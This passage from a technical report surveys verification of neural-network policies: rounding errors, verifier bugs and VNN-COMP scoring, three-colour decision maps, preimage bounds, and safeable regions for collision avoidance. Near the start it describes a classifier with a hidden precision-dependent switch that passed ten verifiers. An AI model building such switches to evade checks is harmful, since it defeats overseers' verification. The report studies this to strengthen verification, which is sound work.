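The same looseness could be useful in a map. An exact map colours each area right up to the boundary, where rounding could change the action, while a map based on over-approximation leaves cells there undecided. An engineer could also leave points near the boundary undecided in an exact map, by colouring a point only if the winning score leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing. The margin has to come from an analysis of the implementation that will run, and they consider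 a tight analysis extremely difficult. As an alternative, they suggest restricting the network's weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding removes small errors.

Deliberate tampering is a bigger problem. Szász and colleagues describe a network designed by Zombori and co-authors (2021) to exploit numerical errors in the verifier's own solver. Szász and colleagues instead exploited differences between the network a verifier analyses and the one that runs. They added a hidden switch to a digit classifier that changes the classifier's behaviour depending on how the computer does arithmetic. In one version, the same weights classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version, run with one software library on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed digits one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

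Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, and all ten failed to detect the switch that depends on precision. One of them was DeepPoly, the over-approximating method in Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison. DeepPoly allows for its own rounding errors, but its bounds enclose the result of exact arithmetic, which the deployed network doesn't compute. For the same reason, Szász and colleagues note, running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem.

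How much this matters depends on who supplied the policy. If operators trained it themselves, the map is probably unreliable only in a thin band along each boundary. If it came from somebody they don't trust, a normal-looking map doesn't protect them, since the deployed policy could differ from it everywhere. Szász and colleagues find that bounds remain valid when the hardware always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. This is easier to arrange for a small network on one fixed computer than for software that runs on many devices.

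### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also report a false proof because of a bug, which is hard to notice when no other tool can find a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of one benchmark. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

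Zhou and colleagues made test cases with known answers. They trained networks to misclassify a chosen point while resisting the standard attacks that search for such points. The 26 resulting networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug.

Three verifiers reported false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two compute bounds with the same software package, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both therefore reported false proofs on the same networks, and an engineer who used one to check the other would have seen them agree. The package's developers have since fixed the bug.

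The results are better for the kind of network mapped so far in this report. Of the 206 hidden counterexamples, 137 were in plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks, and no verifier reported a false proof for any of them. In most of these cases the verifiers reached no verdict, which is sound but uninformative.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) provides a broader test each year. In 2025 its organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore counts incorrect results twice, first requiring a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers rerun it, and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

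| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The counts rise because the tolerance, a millionth in the output, allows more counterexamples, and each one contradicts any proof reported for that instance. Hundreds of verdicts were right or wrong depending on whether the tolerance was applied.

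The organisers changed the rule for 2026, so that a counterexample now overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any tolerance in one fixed software environment (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A near miss within 10⁻⁴ still earns points for the tool that found it, but doesn't count against the others. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the implementation.

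A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a time-out scores zero, so developers have a strong reason not to let their tools guess. Even so, in the 2026 results, NeuralSAT solved 2,637 instances but gave 94 incorrect answers, and Agate, which its developer describes as an early work in progress, gave 955. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances and gave one incorrect answer. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Still, error counts vary enough between tools that anyone reading a verified map should know which tool and version produced it.

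### Proofs that a second program can check

One response to buggy verifiers is to use proof-producing verifiers, which return a proof with each verdict. A much simpler program can check that proof without repeating the search.

For the earlier proof that the toy network's output never exceeds 1.5, the record would list two cases, x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and the contradiction that rules out a violation in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every x and that each contradiction follows, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. A bug in the search can then waste time or miss a proof, but a correct checker will still reject any false proof the search produces.

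Isac and co-authors published a proof-producing method for neural networks in 2022, and other groups have followed. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, so entrants don't yet have to supply them. Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing method works with only one verifier and can't be used to test others.

An exact decision map could come with a similar check. The checker would repeat SyReNN's corner tests on each polygon in the finished map, using exact fractions, and then add up the polygons' areas. Two polygons cannot overlap, because each has its own combination of activation pattern and winning action, so the total must equal the area of the slice, and any shortfall would mean that a piece is missing. In the toy policy, "high" covers 33/64 of the square, so "low" must cover the other 31/64.

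A checked proof still applies only to the encoded network. The checker would accept a valid proof about shifted ReLUs even if the running policy used ELUs, and it would miss a switch that depends on rounding on the deployed computer.

### Sampled and top-ranked actions

Pensieve, as published, makes its final choice by a random draw, so viewers may often receive a rate other than the one on the map. Suppose the six scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0, −1 and −1. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 48%, 29%, 11%, 7%, 2% and 2%. The map shows only the first action, although the policy picks one of the others slightly more than half the time.

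Some actions may have no colour on the map. Dethise and colleagues proved that Pensieve never ranks 1200 kbps highest under conditions that should have suited that rate, including a steady connection at that speed. Pensieve still selects it occasionally because its choice involves a random draw.

Sampling also complicates one of the more reassuring findings from the Pensieve maps, that the policy keeps its previous rate within a certain band. At the edge of the band, 300 and 750 kbps have equal scores and therefore equal probabilities, so a policy that samples will switch often there, even though the map shows it keeping its rate. How far this switching extends into the band depends on how quickly the two scores diverge, which the maps don't show.

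Zangooei and colleagues reply that agents in systems and networking mostly act deterministically once deployed. During training, an agent needs random choices to explore, but afterwards it commonly takes the most probable action, which makes its behaviour reproducible. They support this with citations rather than a survey of deployed systems. If they are right, the top-ranked map is the correct one for most deployments. An engineer can check whether it is correct for a particular policy by reading the code that selects the action.

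For a policy that does sample, the map could show where one action is almost certain. With six actions, the top one has a probability of at least 95% whenever its score leads each of the others by 4.56 or more. This condition is linear in the scores, so the solver can handle it in the same way as the condition for being top-ranked. The map would then colour only the areas where the lead is that large. Even at 95% per chunk, the policy would choose a rate other than the top-ranked one for an average of seven or eight of the 150 four-second chunks in a ten-minute video.

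### From polygons to pixels

The final step, drawing the map, can also make a correct result misleading. The Racetrack tool built by Groß and colleagues can show the score of every action as well as the action chosen. In their benchmark, both the rewards and the true values that the scores are meant to estimate lie between −100 and 100. The networks' scores went only slightly above 100, but some fell below −1500. After consulting domain experts, Groß and colleagues clamped the scores to the reward range before turning them into colours.

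This keeps the ordinary scores distinguishable, but it makes −150 and −1500 look the same. That hides a serious error, because no true value can be as low as −1500, so the network's estimate must be badly wrong. Clamping can also distort the tool's summary symbol, which adds up the possible directions of acceleration, weighted by their scores. If "left" scores −150 and "right" scores −1500, both become −100 and cancel out. The symbol then shows no difference between them, although the network scores "left" far higher.

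The tool also has a full-range option, which divides every score by the largest absolute value. If one score is −1500, 100 and −100 become 0.07 and −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the best and worst legitimate scores have almost the same colour. An inspector would need to look at both versions. The clamp doesn't affect the tool's simplest symbol, which shows only the chosen action.

A decision map can lose small regions when it is drawn, because the image has a limited number of pixels. The modified toy policy from the previous section has a strip of "high" between t = 0.30325 and t = 0.30675, which SyReNN would find and include in its list of polygons. If the map is then drawn 200 pixels high, with each pixel taking the colour at its centre, the nearest centres are at t = 0.3025 and t = 0.3075, so the strip falls between two rows and disappears. Even though the underlying map is exact,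 the image shows the policy only at sampled points. The ACAS Xu slice with 33,200 linear regions would average fewer than eight pixels per region on a 500 by 500 image. Zooming in helps only if the inspector already knows where to look, so it is safer to have the program list the smallest areas of each colour alongside the picture.

Unfinished searches can disappear in a similar way. Dethise and colleagues report time-outs in their tables. In one case, they asked whether arbitrary values for the past download times could change Pensieve's decision, and the solver had no answer after an hour. They don't explain how a time-out would appear on a map, where the solver adds polygons one at a time. If the solver stopped before finding the last "high" polygon in the original toy policy, the one in the right triangle, 9/64 of the square would have no colour. The gap would be visible on a white background,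 but if the software had first painted the whole square in the colour for "low" and then drawn "high" on top, the gap would look like a proved "low" region.

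## Maps that account for the inputs not drawn

The inspection argument assumes that the map covers the states that matter. But a slice gives no information about the policy at other values of the inputs held fixed, even if it is exact, matches the running policy and is drawn without losing any polygons. A small extension of the toy streaming policy shows how much this can leave out.

### A third input for the toy policy

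The toy policy chooses between "high" and "low" quality from the buffer b and the throughput t. Suppose it also receives r, the share of the viewer's monthly data allowance already used, which runs from 0 to 1. The score of "high" is unchanged, but the score of "low" changes from a constant 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.5r. As the allowance runs out, "high" therefore needs a higher score for the policy to choose it.

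To draw a map over b and t, an engineer has to hold r at some value. If c is the score of "low" at that value, "high" wins wherever its own score is above c. In the four triangles of the square, that gives these areas:

- left: (1 − c)²/4
- top: (1 − c²)/4
- right: (1 − c)²/4
- bottom: 0

They add up to (1 − c)(3 − c)/4.

| r | Score of "low" | Area of "high" | Area of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 33/64 = 51.6% | 31/64 = 48.4% |
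| 0.5 | 0.50 | 20/64 = 31.25% | 44/64 = 68.75% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 9/64 = 14.1% | 55/64 = 85.9% |

Raising r can change the action from "high" to "low" but never from "low" to "high". So the 14.1% of the square that is "high" at r = 1 is "high" at every r, and the 48.4% that is "low" at r = 0 is "low" at every r. In the remaining 37.5%, the action depends on r.

A three-colour map shows these areas together. In the sketch below, each symbol stands for the midpoint of a small square. H means the action is always "high", L means it is always "low", and a dot means it depends on r. The buffer increases from left to right.

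```
t = 0.95   H H H H H H H H H H
t = 0.85   H . . . . . . . . H
t = 0.75   . . . . . . . . . .
t = 0.65   . . . . . . . . . .
t = 0.55   . . . L L L L . . .
t = 0.45   . . L L L L L L . .
t = 0.35   . L L L L L L L L .
t = 0.25   L L L L L L L L L L
t = 0.15   L L L L L L L L L L
t = 0.05   L L L L L L L L L L
```

The slice at r = 0.5 has no dots. It colours 20/64 of the square "high", but only 9/64 is "high" at every r, so more than half of its "high" area would change colour at some other value of r. So would 13/44, or about 30%, of its "low" area. An inspector who sees only the slice cannot tell which parts would change.

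### Averages that never occur

Dethise and colleagues held Pensieve's other inputs at their averages in the data, but a set of averages may be a state that never occurs. If half the viewers have used almost none of their allowance and the other half have used it all, the average r is 0.5 and no viewer is near it. The slice at r = 0.5 then shows the wrong action over 13/64 of the square for viewers at r = 0, and over 11/64 for viewers at r = 1.

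With more inputs, the averages can contradict each other. Pensieve receives both the speed and the download time of each recent chunk. Suppose two 3,000-kilobit chunks arrive, one at 3,000 kbps in 1 second and the other at 500 kbps in 6 seconds. The average speed is 1,750 kbps and the average time is 3.5 seconds, which together imply a chunk of 6,125 kilobits, about twice the size of either. Averaging angles can produce worse errors. Intruders 170 degrees to the left and 170 degrees to the right are both behind the aircraft, but the average of their angles is zero, which means straight ahead.

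A three-colour map avoids choosing values for the inputs not drawn by letting them take every value in their ranges. Some combinations of these values are impossible, and including them can make the map overly cautious by enlarging the area marked as dependent. The single-colour areas remain correct, because an action that wins for every combination also wins for the ones that occur.

Narrower ranges for the undrawn inputs shrink the dependent share further. In the toy map, it falls from 37.5% to 7.5% if r stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The map then holds only while r is in that range, but a simple program can check this while the policy runs.

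### Bounding, colouring and splitting

The toy map came from a formula. For a real network, a program can build a three-colour map from boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit on every input.

1. Divide the plot into cells. For each cell, form a box that covers the cell on the plotted inputs and the full range of every held input.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each action's score over the box.
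3. If one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, give the cell that action's colour.
4. Otherwise, look for two settings of the held inputs at which different actions win across the whole cell. If they exist, mark the cell as dependent.
5. If neither test succeeds, split the box in half along one input and repeat. When the pieces reach a size limit, mark whatever is left as undecided.

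Splitting a box along a held input gives two boxes over the same cell, and the cell gets a colour only if the same action wins in both.

"High" always wins in the cell with b between 0.4 and 0.6 and t between 0.95 and 1, but the program can't prove this without splitting the cell. It uses interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, which finds the lowest and highest value of each weighted sum separately. Both b + t − 1 and t − b lie between 0.35 and 0.6, so the score of "high" is bounded between 0.7 and 1.2. The score of "low" can be as large as 0.75, so the ranges overlap. The bound of 0.7 is too low because it assumes b = 0.4 in one sum and b = 0.6 in the other. After a split at b = 0.5, the score of "high" is at least 0.8 in both halves, so the program can colour them.

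In the cell with b between 0.1 and 0.2 and t between 0.6 and 0.7, the score of "high" lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This is above the score of "low" at r = 0 and below it at r = 1, so which score is higher depends on r throughout the cell.

Dependent cells and undecided cells need different colours. A dependent cell means the policy can give two viewers with the same buffer and throughput different quality. An undecided cell only reflects the limits of the computation, and further splitting might give it any of the three colours. If the software leaves both kinds white, an inspector can't tell whether to investigate the policy or run the program for longer.

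### Interval bisection and the violation rate

ProVe, a 2021 verification tool that Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli present in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same kind of repeated splitting. They designed it for rules of thumb that cover a large range of states, such as "if an intruder is close on the left, never turn left". The engineer supplies the rule and the box of states to which it applies. ProVe bounds the scores with interval arithmetic and sorts pieces of the box into those where the rule holds throughout, those where it fails throughout, and those where the bounds overlap, which it splits again.

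Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, so ProVe needs many pieces. But the pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. On 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, while Neurify, a verifier that computes tighter bounds but is harder to run in parallel, took 25,527. Most of the difference came from one property, which took Neurify more than five hours. ProVe was slower on four of the 15.

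ProVe also needs a limit on how finely it splits. For a wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues set this limit to the precision of its laser sensor. Their formula for halving a box leaves a gap of about that size between the two halves, so the proof for an area holds only at the sensor's resolution.

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer whether a policy breaks a rule in one corner of the box or across half of it. ProVe instead reports a violation rate, the volume of the pieces where the rule fails divided by the volume of the whole box. Corsi and colleagues tested whether this rate is related to safety. They picked six collision-avoidance networks from many with similar rewards, choosing ones with very different violation rates on two rules, the rule about intruders on the left and its mirror image for intruders on the right.

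| Violation rate (approximate) | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% |
| 40% | 9.34% |
| 30% | 8.22% |
| 20% | 5.04% |
| 10% | 3.71% |
| 5% | 0.72% |

A comparison network that satisfied all 15 standard properties had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, only slightly better than the best of the six. This is good evidence that networks with similar rewards can differ greatly in safety, and that checking a couple of common-sense rules can reveal the differences. It is weaker evidence about crashes, because the collision figures measure wrong advice at single moments. They come from comparing each network's advisories with the correct ones in a set of dangerous encounters.

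Corsi and colleagues also applied ProVe to two robot policies, one with 12 inputs for the wheeled robot and one with nine for an arm. Networks with the same success rate again had quite different violation rates. Violations became more common late in training, which they attribute to the robots learning shorter, riskier paths.

One proposal for the arm is to store the violating boxes and check each state against the list before the arm moves. A movement takes about 0.01 seconds, and at the arm's low violation rate, searching the list always took less time than that. At a violation rate of about 12%, the calculated search time is 1.02 seconds, which is too slow.

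### What a percentage of volume leaves out

Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure. They base this on 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a benchmark in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart rarely came near the states where the rule failed. The bound holds for CartPole but not in general, because the violation rate is based on volume, which gives common and rare states equal weight.

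The toy policy is a counterexample. It breaks the rule "choose low when the buffer is below 0.25 and the throughput is below 0.5" when t − b is greater than 0.25 + 0.5r. This happens in 1/24 of the box, so the violation rate is 4.2%. But for a viewer with a slow connection at the start of the month, whose buffer and r are both close to 0 while t varies between 0.35 and 0.5, the policy breaks the rule on every decision.

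The percentage also depends on the scale used for the inputs. Suppose a caching policy handles files of 10 to 1000 kilobytes and fails on every file smaller than 100 kilobytes. The failures cover 9% of the range on a linear scale and 50% on a logarithmic one. The engineer also chooses the box, and widening it to include more harmless states lowers the percentage without changing the policy.

These distortions grow with the number of inputs. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, therefore look for violations only near recorded collisions. Whenever their robot collides during training, they draw a small box around the state just before the collision, for example 0.05 wide in each input. Their illustration has seven inputs. If each runs from 0 to 1, the box fills less than a billionth of the input space, so a fault inside it would barely change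 any overall percentage. Measuring inside such boxes tests the policy near states that really occurred, but it misses faults in places the robot never reached in training.

An engineer could log states from ordinary use and count how many fall into each colour of the map. In the toy example, the decision depends on r in 37.5% of the map's area, but the share of decisions in ordinary use that depend on r could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

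### Preimages from the inside and the outside

An engineer can compute an action's preimage in the full input space and then draw sections of it, instead of working through a plot cell by cell. Matoba and Fleuret published an exact method for this in 2020. The preimage it computes contains every state in the analysed input range that leads to the action, and no others.

In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call exact preimages intractable for large networks because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. They ran the exact method on a network with two inputs and 20 ReLUs that picks one of four parking lots from a car's position, and the method took 53 minutes on average. Exactness alone can't explain that time, since SyReNN, which is also exact, mapped two-dimensional slices of a 300-ReLU network in about 11 seconds.

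Their other test for the exact method was VCAS, a collision avoidance system that takes the relative altitude of two aircraft, the climb rate of each, and a time. It consists of nine networks, each with 21 hidden units and nine possible advisories. Computing the exact preimage of one advisory took about 106 minutes and produced 131 polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which presents an earlier form of PREMAP, gives the input ranges for this comparison, with the intruder's climb rate fixed at 30. Even this exact result is therefore a slice, with three varying inputs instead of two, and it doesn't cover an intruder that climbs at any other rate.

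PREMAP approximates the preimage, the set of states that lead to a given action, with an inner and an outer bound. On a map, every state inside the inner bound leads to the action, and no state outside the outer bound does. The area between the two bounds is undecided.

To find these bounds, PREMAP replaces each ReLU that might switch with two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. If the unit's weighted sum z runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, the lines are:

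- lower line: αz, for any α between 0 and 1
- upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the three-input toy policy, both weighted sums run from −1 to 1. With α = 1, the score of "high" is at least (b + t − 1) + (t − b) = 2t − 1. "High" is therefore certain to win when 2t − 1 > 0.25 + 0.5r, that is, when t > 0.625 + 0.25r. This one polytope fills 25% of the cube of possible states. The true preimage of "high" fills 31.8%, so the inner bound covers 79% of it.

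The outer bound is much looser. The upper lines limit the score of "high" to t + 0.5, which rules out "high" only where t < 0.5r − 0.25. That region is 6% of the cube, so 69% remains undecided.

PREMAP then tightens the bounds by adjusting α to enlarge the inner bound or shrink the outer one, and by splitting the input region where that would improve the approximation most. Users can stop it at any point and keep a valid result. By default it stops at a target coverage, the volume of the bound divided by the volume of the true preimage. The polytopes are proven bounds, but the coverage is an estimate because PREMAP measures the volume of the true preimage by sampling.

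With a target of covering 90% of the preimage from the inside, PREMAP needed an average of four polytopes and about one second for the parking network, and 15 polytopes and 11 seconds for VCAS.

Kotha and co-authors' INVPROP (2023) began as a method for computing outer bounds. It assumes that the chosen action wins and uses this to tighten the bounds on units deeper inside the network. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PREMAP, compared the two methods. On the parking network, INVPROP computed an outer bound faster than PREMAP, and its bound exceeded the true volume by 5.9%, against PREMAP's 8.1%. PREMAP did better overall on three larger control policies. In the hardest comparison, the inner approximation from a later version of INVPROP covered 44% of the preimage after six minutes, while PREMAP's covered 77% in 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to how PREMAP chooses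 which region to split next and where to cut it, which they say improves the approximation more than tightening the bounds inside the network does on its own.

An engineer needs an inner bound to prove that a policy brakes in at least 90% of a region, because an outer bound may include states in which the policy does not brake. To guarantee that a dangerous action never occurs outside a marked area, the engineer needs an outer bound.

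### Boxes that are probably right

Computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, respond by giving up certainty. Their method, RF-ProVe, works as follows:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random states and record whether each one leads to the chosen action.
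2. Train many small decision trees on the results. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes in which every sampled state led to the action.
4. Draw n new random states in each of these boxes, and discard the box if any of them leads to a different action.

If less than a share R of a box leads to the action, the chance that n random states from the box all lead to it is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to a tolerated risk δ gives the number of states to sample, n = ln δ / ln R. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so n is 1,379. If all 1,379 states lead to the action, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the box's volume does too.

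The comparison includes ε-ProVe, an earlier probabilistic method that uses a single decision tree. Lunar Lander is a simulated spacecraft landing, and in Dubins Rejoin one aircraft has to fly into formation with another. The targets were 90% coverage for VCAS and Dubins Rejoin and 75% for Lunar Lander. "Error" is the measured share of the coloured volume where the policy's action differs from the one the map shows.

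| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
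| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656.5 |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260.2 |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target on Dubins Rejoin, and its boxes are few enough for a person to go through. On Lunar Lander, however, ε-ProVe finished in about a fifth of the time RF-ProVe took.

Without the retest in step 4, the error rose to about 3.5% on Lunar Lander and 3.4% on Dubins Rejoin, although every box had looked pure on the original samples.

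A coloured box from RF-ProVe is a weaker claim than a polytope from PREMAP. PREMAP's inner bound errs only by leaving states out, whereas RF-ProVe's boxes can also include states where the policy does something else. Those states may lie together in a strip. If a strip takes up 0.1% of a box, the retest misses it about 25% of the time. (It would almost certainly have caught the wider strip that fell between the rows of the 101 by 101 grid earlier, because random samples do not line up with it.)

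The stated confidence applies to each box separately. A forest produces many candidate boxes, so the chance that at least one bad box gets through can be well above 0.1%. Allowing for 1,000 candidates would only double n, to 2,757. RF-ProVe also skips the retest for any box that already contains n of the original samples. The calculation doesn't strictly cover that case, because the tree fitted the box's edges to those same samples.

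Marzari and colleagues also prove a guarantee about coverage, but it gives these results little support. It assumes that the true preimage is a collection of boxes, while the preimages of ReLU networks usually have slanted edges. Under that assumption, the guaranteed share is ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ, where N is the number of inputs and k measures how wide the true boxes are compared with the finest cut a tree can make. For k = 10, this gives 64% with two inputs and 17% with eight. With four inputs and trees of the depth they chose, the theorem also requires more than 1.4 billion samples, while the experiments used 20,000. The evidence for the coverage figures in the table therefore comes from measurement with 10,000 test samples.

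Whether a small error is acceptable depends on what the coloured region is used for. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, use enumeration to mark regions where a robot's policy is unsafe, so that a second controller can correct its actions there. They accept that some safe states may be marked as unsafe, but not the reverse. Guaranteeing this would require an outer bound on the unsafe states, or an inner bound on the safe ones with everything else treated as unsafe. Boxes that cover 90% of the unsafe states would leave the other 10% unmarked and apparently safe.

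### How large a policy these methods can handle

The largest policy in these preimage comparisons, for Dubins Rejoin, has two layers of 256 ReLUs, and the Lunar Lander policy has two layers of 64. Both tests restricted the range of at least one input. When Zhang and colleagues widened one velocity input for Dubins Rejoin from ±0.1 to ±0.3, the number of polytopes needed for 75% coverage from the inside grew from 211 to 677, and the time grew from three minutes to almost ten. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues reprint the coverage, error and time figures from the RF-ProVe comparison as their benchmark for enumeration methods, and name network depth and the number of inputs as the main obstacles.

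Methods can handle more inputs if each one varies only a little. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues analysed a robot policy that receives 15 distance readings and the positions and orientations of the robot and its target, but they examined only the neighbourhoods of recorded unsafe states. Zhang and colleagues applied PREMAP to a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and six layers of 100 units. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP still covered 75% of the preimage.

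A three-colour map is a different problem, because its held inputs run over their whole ranges. The closest test in *PREMAP* let a small patch of pixels take any value while the rest of the image stayed fixed. With nine free pixels in the centre, a single polytope covered everything in under three seconds. With 16, PREMAP took more than eight minutes and used 678 polytopes, but covered only 43%. The limit will differ for other networks, but coverage can evidently fall sharply with only a few more free inputs.

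For ACAS Xu, a plot of 100 by 100 cells, with each of the three held inputs cut into ten pieces, has 10 million boxes. DeepPoly took 14 milliseconds per box in Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison. At that speed, a rough estimate is 39 hours for one network and 73 days for all 45. Graphics processors could shorten this considerably, and a program that splits boxes only where necessary would need fewer of them.

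Pensieve is much harder to map. A map that plots two of its 25 inputs has 23 held inputs, and cutting each once gives 8.4 million boxes for every cell. At the same speed, a 100 by 100 map would take 37 years, and bounds over such wide boxes would probably leave much of it undecided.

Engineers can use what they know about the system to reduce the number of free inputs. On a steady connection, the eight recent speeds all equal the plotted throughput, and if the bit rate was steady too, the eight download times follow from that throughput. The eight remaining held inputs are the six sizes of the next chunk, the number of chunks left and the last bit rate. Cutting each once gives 256 boxes per cell and a running time of about ten hours. The map would cover only steady connections, but a viewer most needs the policy to choose well when the connection suddenly drops.

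## Maps of what happens after many decisions

Even a map that accounts for every input held fixed shows only one choice in each state. A streaming player makes 150 choices during a ten-minute video, and ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second. The inspection argument therefore also depends on individually acceptable choices producing acceptable behavior over time.

Decisions that each look sensible can lead to a crash within two steps. Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it raises its speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and then moves forward by a number of cells equal to its new speed. It starts at speed 2 with four free cells ahead. The policy accelerates, so the car moves three cells at speed 3 and has one free cell left. The policy then brakes, but at speed 2 the car still hits the wall. Both choices would look sensible on a decision map, because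 the car sped up when the road was clear and braked when the wall was close. But once the car had accelerated, nothing the policy did at the second step could have prevented the crash.

The reachable states of a closed loop, here the car and its policy, are all the states it can enter from a given set of starting states. The loop is safe if none of these states is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues list only three methods that reason about many steps in this way. Such reasoning takes a lot of computation because over-approximated sets of reachable states tend to become looser with every step and need more splitting.

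### States from which safety can still be kept

One way around this is to work out, from the physics alone, which states can still be kept safe. In the example, a car at speed 2 needs one free cell to stop, a car at speed 3 needs 2 + 1 = 3, and a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2. In the sketch below, S marks the states from which the car can still stop.

```
free cells   0 1 2 3 4 5 6
speed 4      . . . . . . S
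speed 3      . . . S S S S
speed 2      . S S S S S S
speed 1      S S S S S S S
```

From speed 2 with four free cells, braking or holding speed leads to another S, while accelerating leads to a dot. If the policy always moves the car from one S to another, the car never crashes. An engineer with this map can therefore go back to checking single decisions.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) did this for VerticalCAS, a simplified policy that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It resembles the VCAS system from the preimage comparisons, but each of its nine networks has 270 hidden units. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which an intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

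Suppose an aircraft and an intruder are both flying level and will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 10 seconds. The network advises the aircraft to climb at 1500 feet per minute or more, or at least 25 feet per second. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, reaches 25 feet per second after about 3 seconds and is 211 feet higher after 10. If the intruder is at the aircraft's original altitude, it passes safely below. If it is 150 feet above that altitude, the climb reduces the vertical separation to 61 feet and causes a near collision.

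The climb may still be acceptable in the second case, because the network can change its advice a second later. Julian and colleagues call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it until the next decision and still avoid the intruder by strengthening or reversing the manoeuvre at that point. They require the network to choose a safeable advisory whenever one exists. Each choice then leaves a safeable option for the next decision, so a network that always meets the requirement prevents every avoidable collision.

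The boundaries of these regions are curves, which the verifier Reluplex cannot handle. Julian and colleagues converted them as follows:

1. Divide the aircraft's climb rates into 100 ranges, each 2 feet per second wide, and draw the boundaries for the worst rate in each range.
2. Replace the curves with straight segments, placed so that the unsafeable region can only grow.
3. Leave out the states in which no advisory is safeable.
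4. Cut the rest of the region into narrow slices of time, each with one straight upper edge and one straight lower edge.
5. For each slice, ask Reluplex whether the network ever ranks the unsafeable advisory highest.

This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours. Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%). The network advised "clear of conflict" in 2,605 of these. To check whether the straight segments caused the counterexamples, Julian and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with segments between 0.125 and 2 seconds long, on either side of the curve. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time.

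The decision map had shown little sign of the problem. When Julian and colleagues plotted the original score table and the network side by side, the network looked like a smoothed version of the table. But the unsafeable region for "clear of conflict", drawn over the network's map, extended well into the area where the network gave that advice.

They also plotted the counterexamples for one network as a heat map. Most of them fall about 7 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The white area in the middle of the map was not checked because no advisory is safeable there, so its lack of counterexamples is not evidence of safety. The density of points is also a poor guide to how much of the space is unsafe, since Reluplex returns at most one point per slice and that point tends to be on the edge.

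Some of the violations may not be worth fixing. In places, the region where a climb is unsafeable meets the region where a descent is unsafeable at a single point. To avoid any violation, the network would have to switch between climb and descent advisories exactly at that point, which an approximation of a table will almost never do. Julian and colleagues consider this requirement too strict and propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable.

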